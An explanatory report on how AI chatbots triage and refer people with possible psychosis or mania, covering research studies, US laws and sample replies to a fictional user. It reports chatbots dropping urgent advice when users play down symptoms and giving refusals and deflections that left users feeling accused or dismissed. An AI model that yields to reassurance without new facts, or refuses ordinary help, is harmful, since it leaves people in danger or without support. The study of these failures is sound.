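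People who wait longer for treatment tend to recover less fully, but the wait may not be the cause, because an illness that develops slowly is easier to overlook and may also be harder to treat. The TIPS study in Norway and Denmark came closer to testing the effect of delay. One Norwegian area ran a public information campaign and set up teams that assessed people quickly, while two other areas carried on as usual. The median wait was 5 weeks in the campaign area and 16 weeks elsewhere. Ten years later, 31% of patients from the campaign area had recovered, against 15% of the others. But the researchers had not assigned the areas at random, and they lost touch with more patients in the comparison areas.

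A 20-year study of patients in Suffolk County, New York, gives reason to doubt that earlier hospital admission improves long-term outcomes. Patients who had waited longer were worse off at first admission, largely because their illness was further along. Those admitted earlier later declined to a similar level.

Prompt treatment probably helps, but the benefit builds up over weeks and months. A first suspicion of psychosis therefore justifies an appointment soon, but rarely an ambulance if there is no other danger. A person who writes to a chatbot in the third week of symptoms and reaches a clinic in the fifth has waited far less time than most of the RAISE patients. Nobody seems to have measured whether chatbots shorten or lengthen this wait.

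### Physical illnesses that look like psychosis

Fever, seizures and confusion belong at the top of the table because they suggest a physical illness is affecting the brain. In anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, the best-known form of autoimmune encephalitis, the immune system attacks receptors that nerve cells use to communicate. About four in five patients are female, and many are young adults. The illness often starts with a headache or fever, and within days the person may become paranoid, agitated or unable to sleep. Seizures, strange movements of the face or limbs, trouble speaking and reduced consciousness can follow over the next few weeks.

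Someone who sees only the paranoia could reasonably mistake this for a first episode of psychosis. But antipsychotics do not treat the cause, and some patients react badly to them. Treatment requires drugs that calm the immune system, and sometimes surgery to remove a tumour that set off the attack. In a study of 577 patients, about 80% had a good outcome within two years, and those who started treatment early did better.

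The illness is rare, with perhaps one or two new cases per million people a year, so a chatbot should not raise it with everyone who feels watched. It can ask about fever, severe headache, seizures, and new trouble with moving or speaking. Any of these in someone whose mental state has changed over days or weeks is a reason to go to hospital.

Delirium is much more common, particularly in older people. It is sudden confusion caused by infection, medicines, alcohol withdrawal or another physical problem. The person's attention comes and goes over the day, and they may not know where they are. People in psychosis usually do know, even if they have a strange explanation for being there.

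Visual symptoms can also have other causes. A sudden shower of floaters, flashes of light or a dark curtain across part of the view can mean a retina is coming loose, which needs an eye examination the same day. Daniel's static has been steady for six weeks and covers everything he sees, so it doesn't match those symptoms, but an eye test would still be sensible.

### How well do models judge urgency?

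Triage means sorting patients by urgency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) is the largest psychiatric test of it. GPT-5.4 wrote 112 fictional cases covering 28 kinds of problem, each at four levels of urgency, and a psychiatrist checked them all. Another model turned each case into a message from the patient or someone close to them, and 15 chatbots then chose an urgency level for each message.

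| Correct level | Chose correctly | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 46% | 54% | Not possible |
| Within a week | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Within 24–48 hours | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Emergency | 94% | Not possible | 6% |

The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. In nearly all their other mistakes, they overestimated the urgency. Four chatbots, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every "within a week" case wrong. If Daniel's first message belongs at the 24–48 hour level, chatbots like these would send someone like him to an emergency department about half the time.

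Two open models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, accounted for 14 of the 23 missed emergencies. Seven chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed none. But each chatbot was tested on only 28 emergencies, so one that missed none could still have a true miss rate as high as 12%.

In the missed cases, the chatbots often described the danger correctly but chose the lower level because the person was not suicidal or violent. Seven chatbots underrated the case of a person with severe panic who had barely eaten for five days and could not stay safe alone. Five underrated the case of an agitated, wandering patient with dementia and delirium, and two underrated that of a manic architect who was selling his assets to fund a delusional venture. The table of signs above therefore includes being unable to eat, drink or keep out of danger.

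Doctors disagree about these cases too. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 50 clinicians rate the same cases, and each case received five to eight ratings. Two clinicians chose the same level 63% of the time, compared with 58% for a clinician and a chatbot. Some of the chatbots' "errors" are therefore judgments on which doctors would also disagree. The clinicians were also a doubtful standard, because only one was recorded as a psychiatrist and 38 had no clear specialty on record.

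The over-alarm may be fairly easy to reduce, because the chatbots mostly ranked the cases in a sensible order but set their thresholds too low. Weilnhammer and colleagues worked out a translation rule for each chatbot, such as reading its "within 24–48 hours" as "within a week". On reworded versions of the same cases, the rules raised average accuracy from 51% to 68% without increasing the number of missed emergencies. It is unknown whether they would work on entirely new cases.

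The test was also easier than real life. A typical message was about 560 words long and contained every fact needed for the decision, whereas Daniel wrote a few sentences and left out whether he felt exhausted or full of energy. The chatbots were told not to ask questions, so the study could not show whether they would have asked him about this.

Other tests found more missed emergencies. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) examined the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The service gave insufficiently urgent advice in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). All 64 involved either asthma or a complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In another 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis, the service missed none. It seems to have recognized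 the well-known emergencies but underrated those that depend on how an illness is developing, as mania and early psychosis also do.

The crisis banner in ChatGPT Health, which links to the American 988 crisis line, appeared inconsistently. When a fictional 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses. It appeared in none of 16 after the researchers added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on whether someone is suicidal. Across 14 versions of suicidal messages, the banner appeared for only four.

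*Large language models for late-life depression* found that ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao understated the urgency in 10% to 22% of answers and overstated it in 8% to 11%. For cases that called for a crisis response, ChatGPT gave a complete one in 12 of 30 answers and Doubao in 4 of 30. Even an answer with the right level of urgency may therefore leave out what the person needs to do.

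### When the user plays it down

People often minimize their symptoms because they are afraid, can't miss work or feel wonderful. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots built for India, Kenya and South Africa with simulated users who did this. The chatbots ran on ChatGPT, Claude or MedGemma, a medical model. They recognized emergencies at first, then withdrew their advice when the user made light of the symptoms without adding new facts. One simulated mother's child had an ear infection, a bad headache and sensitivity to light, which can mean meningitis. A chatbot agreed with her that, because it was late, the clinic could wait until morning.

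Mittal and colleagues don't report how often this happened in the results they summarize. Two of the six authors work for UserTrace, which developed the test. The cases were mainly about physical health, but the same weakness would be dangerous in mania, where feeling great is a symptom. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that in borderline cases, the recommended level changed in 13% of responses when family or friends offered reassurance, compared with 3% without it. Most of the changed answers were still medically acceptable.

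The chatbot should lower the urgency of a referral only when the user reports a fact that justifies doing so, such as having slept nine hours on each of the last two nights. A general reassurance like "Honestly, I'm fine" isn't enough.

### How refusals feel to the person

A chatbot can choose the right level of care and still drive the person away by how it ends the conversation. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 Americans, 32 who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 who worked in mental health. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. The study defined a refusal as any reply that failed to engage in the way the user expected, including a polite change of subject.

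The harm began before any refusal, when users came to think of the chatbot as a friend or an expert, partly because of its warm tone and partly because of what they had read. One man was furious when it would not discuss something, because friends "talk to me about everything". Participants wanted the chatbot to explain its limits before anyone came to depend on it.

Some users felt accused when the chatbot refused them. One man mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, though it hadn't when he was young. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt watched and wondered what would happen to the information. A woman felt ashamed when the chatbot told her that a subject was inappropriate. She disliked gentle deflections even more than blunt refusals because they were harder to recognize.

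Afterwards, some users moved to another chatbot, and one felt that "nobody could help me". Others later decided that the advice had been right, including a man who had been angry when ChatGPT told him to get help. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, which made the advice much easier to follow.

Standard referrals also caused problems. A disabled woman found suggestions to take a walk outside upsetting. She also avoided the 988 crisis line because she feared for her privacy and thought a call might bring the police to her home. The professionals mostly supported referring people on because they didn't trust a chatbot in a crisis, but one said that being given only a phone number could feel like "the AI is hanging up on them".

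Both groups wanted the model to ask questions before refusing and to suggest services that fit the person's circumstances. They also wanted some form of continued contact. One professional suggested asking whether the person would rather call 988 or text a crisis line, because making a choice can help someone act.

The study can't show how common these harms are, because only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves and the scenarios came largely from online complaints. Users rated the refusals 3.6 on average and professionals rated them 4.1, both near the midpoint of a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Nobody tested whether the suggested improvements lead more people to get help.

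### What a good referral contains

A model should begin a referral with the reason for it, and the reason should be specific to the person. "Four hours of sleep and a new suspicion about messages are worth checking together" tells Daniel why he is being referred and gives him something to tell the receptionist.

The chatbot should refer Daniel to a service that exists where he lives. If it doesn't know the country, it should ask, because 988 won't help someone in Leeds. In England, Daniel can ring 111 at any hour and choose the mental health option. The chatbot should look up the number rather than recall it, since models sometimes invent helplines as well as references. It should also say what will probably happen on the call, which makes an unfamiliar service less frightening.

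A written summary can save him from having to explain everything at his worst moment. Olisaeloka and colleagues advise clinicians to ask about chatbot use and to consider reading parts of the conversation with the patient, so he could bring those too. The summary might read:

> Daniel is 23. He took LSD on a meditation retreat six weeks ago. Since then he has seen constant fine static, worst on white walls, and trails behind moving objects. The world feels unreal to him, and he sleeps about four hours a night. He has recently begun to wonder whether the trails carry messages. It is not yet known whether he feels tired or energetic, has had any fever, headache or seizure, has taken other drugs or medicines, or has a family history of psychosis or bipolar disorder. He would like to know whether this could be HPPD (lasting visual disturbance after a hallucinogen).

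It records the suspicion as unconfirmed and lists what information is missing, so that a busy doctor doesn't mistake a gap for a negative answer. Daniel should read it before he shows it to anyone, because the chatbot may have misunderstood him.

Someone he trusts can sit with him while he rings, or go with him. That person may also notice things he can't, such as how fast he is talking. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend telling families which warning signs to watch for, including withdrawal from other people and changes in mood.

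The referral should not end the conversation. The chatbot can offer to help him prepare for the call and ask later how it went. It should tell him what would make the problem more urgent, and that it can't ring anyone itself. Once he has a plan, it may be kindest to suggest that he rest and come back tomorrow, rather than keep him up all night.

### When the obvious referral won't work

Often no specialist is available. Few towns have a doctor who knows HPPD, and waiting for one would be a mistake if Daniel has a more urgent problem. A family doctor can check for physical causes, ask about mood and sleep, and refer him to an early-intervention service, which can assess possible psychosis without knowing about HPPD. An eye doctor or neurologist can look into the static separately. A doctor who has never heard of the condition can read a one-page summary with a good reference.

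Some people have asked for help before and felt dismissed. The chatbot can ask what happened and take the answer seriously without deciding that the doctor was wrong. At the next appointment, it may help if the person starts with how their daily life has changed, such as "I've missed two weeks of work", rather than with a diagnosis found online. They can also ask to see someone else, or ask what the doctor has ruled out and when to come back.

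People sometimes have good reason to fear services. Crisis lines in the United States can send emergency services without the caller's consent if they believe a life is in immediate danger. The agency that oversees 988 says this happens in fewer than 2% of calls. A chatbot should give both facts, and should not promise that emergency services will never be sent or that nobody will be kept in hospital. It can truthfully say that most people who see a doctor about sleep or strange thoughts go home afterwards. If the danger is not immediate, it can suggest a family doctor, a text service or a peer-run phone line as a first step.

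Referral is hardest when a delusion includes doctors. If a woman believes her psychiatrist is poisoning her, urging her to see him may persuade her that the chatbot is working with him. Asking who she feels safe with is more useful. She might name a sister, a pharmacist or a different clinic. The chatbot should not send her to anyone in particular before she answers, because if she believes her sister is part of the plot, confiding in the sister could put one of them in danger. She may accept help with sleep even if she rejects any talk of psychosis. If she intends to attack the psychiatrist, the situation is an emergency.

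Sometimes a relative writes on the ill person's behalf. About a quarter of the messages in Weilnhammer and colleagues' test came from another person, because someone who is very confused is unlikely to ask for a triage level. A relative can call a crisis team or an early-intervention service for advice even if the ill person refuses to go, and can call an ambulance if there is danger.

### What the law requires

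American states have made crisis referral a legal duty, but mainly for suicide and self-harm. New York's law took effect in November 2025. It bars anyone from operating an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal or self-harming statements and referring the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* (Mitrani) puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day.

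California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), requires a similar protocol and makes companies publish it. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. That may include a general chatbot with a memory, but not one used only for customer service or office work. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. A high count could mean that a chatbot identifies many people in danger or that it refers many people who aren't, and the count doesn't measure how many of them reached help.

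Twelve states had such laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Only those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the rest were due to take effect in 2027. Some extend the protocol to severe emotional crises or violence towards others. Oregon's comes closest to requiring continued support, because companies will have to use clinical best practice when a user remains suicidal after receiving crisis resources.

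Legal duties towards minors are growing. In September 2026, California's governor signed a law requiring companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). In October, New York banned certain chatbot behaviours towards children.

Illinois instead barred AI from providing therapy in 2025, reserving it for licensed professionals. The law limits what a product may offer but sets no protocol for responding to a user in crisis. A cautious company might respond by having its chatbot avoid mental health altogether, and users would then get more of the refusals that Tang and colleagues describe.

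The European Union's AI Act has no specific rule on crisis referral by general chatbots. It requires companies to tell people they are talking to an AI, and it bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social situation to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause serious harm. The courts would have to decide whether that ban could cover a chatbot that reinforces a delusion.

Daniel's first message mentions neither suicide nor self-harm, so it would not trigger any of the protocols in New York or California. A company could comply with both states' laws even if he kept decoding trails until morning.

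### Features that bring in another person

Companies have begun to build ways of reaching someone outside the chat. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, launched in May, that lets adults name one other adult as their contact if that person agrees. If an automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in, without including any of the conversation.

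Human review should prevent many false alarms, and withholding the transcript protects the user's privacy. But an hour is too long in an emergency, so ChatGPT still has to direct people to emergency services itself. The feature also works only if the user has already set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that a new user received no prompt to set it up. When the reporters asked about it by voice, the chatbot first suggested that they were thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that many people had adopted the feature but gave no figures.

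Suicide prevention specialists gave NPR mixed opinions. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, said people in her support groups had wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman of the University of Alabama pointed out that suicidal people often believe they are a burden, so they may not want to name anyone.

Trusted Contact covers only self-harm. Mania and psychosis need something similar, because a person becoming manic is unlikely to ask for help, while a friend could quickly notice the change. But the user might include the contact in a delusion and then see a notification as proof of a plot. Users can also remove their contact at any time, as they should be able to, and someone growing suspicious may do so. People who have already had an episode could write down, while well, which signs should lead to a message and who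 should receive it.

Anthropic takes a simpler approach with Claude, which displays a banner linking to local helplines when it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm. Neither company's feature hands the conversation to a clinician. One professional in Tang and colleagues' study imagined a chatbot asking permission to pass the user's phone number to a service that would call them. The user wouldn't have to make the first call, but the service would need funding for staff to make it.

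### Daniel at three moments

Suppose Daniel lives in Leeds and shares a flat. On the first night, he is sleeping four hours and has begun to wonder about the messages. He belongs at the second level, and a referral might read:

> I'd like a doctor to assess you today or tomorrow, because you're sleeping so little and have started to wonder about messages. It may be lack of sleep, but if it's the start of something else, it's better to catch it early. You can ring 111 now and choose the mental health option. They'll ask what has been happening and can arrange an urgent assessment. Could your flatmate sit with you while you ring? I can write a short summary for you to read out. If you become confused, get a fever or have a seizure, or feel you might hurt yourself or anyone else, you'll need to ring 999 instead.

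He means to ring but doesn't. The situation becomes an emergency four nights later, when he writes that the trails are telling him to go up to the roof and that he doesn't think he can keep refusing.

> Ring 999 now, or wake your flatmate and ask them to ring. Say that you're being told to go up to the roof and it's getting hard to refuse. Stay indoors with your flatmate, away from the stairs and windows. I can't call for you. Is someone with you now?

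The reply leaves out HPPD, the evidence and any discussion of what the trails are, since each would give him more to read before he acts. If he says the ambulance crew is part of it, the chatbot should stop pressing him to call and focus on getting him to the flatmate, who can call instead. If he says it was only a thought and he feels fine, the advice should stay the same, because nothing has changed.

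Three months later, Daniel writes again. He has been in hospital and now sees an early-intervention team. He sleeps eight hours, no longer thinks the trails mean anything, and is back at work. He still sees the static, though his eye test was normal, and he asks whether anyone else lives with this. A crisis number would be the wrong response and might make him regret asking.

> Yes, other people do, and some find it helps to talk to each other. The Challenging Psychedelic Experiences Project has run online support groups, so I'd check whether one is open now. Your team may know of something local. People in these groups sometimes recommend drugs or tell each other to stop their medication, so it's best to talk to your team before you change anything. If you start sleeping much less, or the trails begin to seem meaningful again, it's important to ring the team that day. How have you been managing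 with the static at work?
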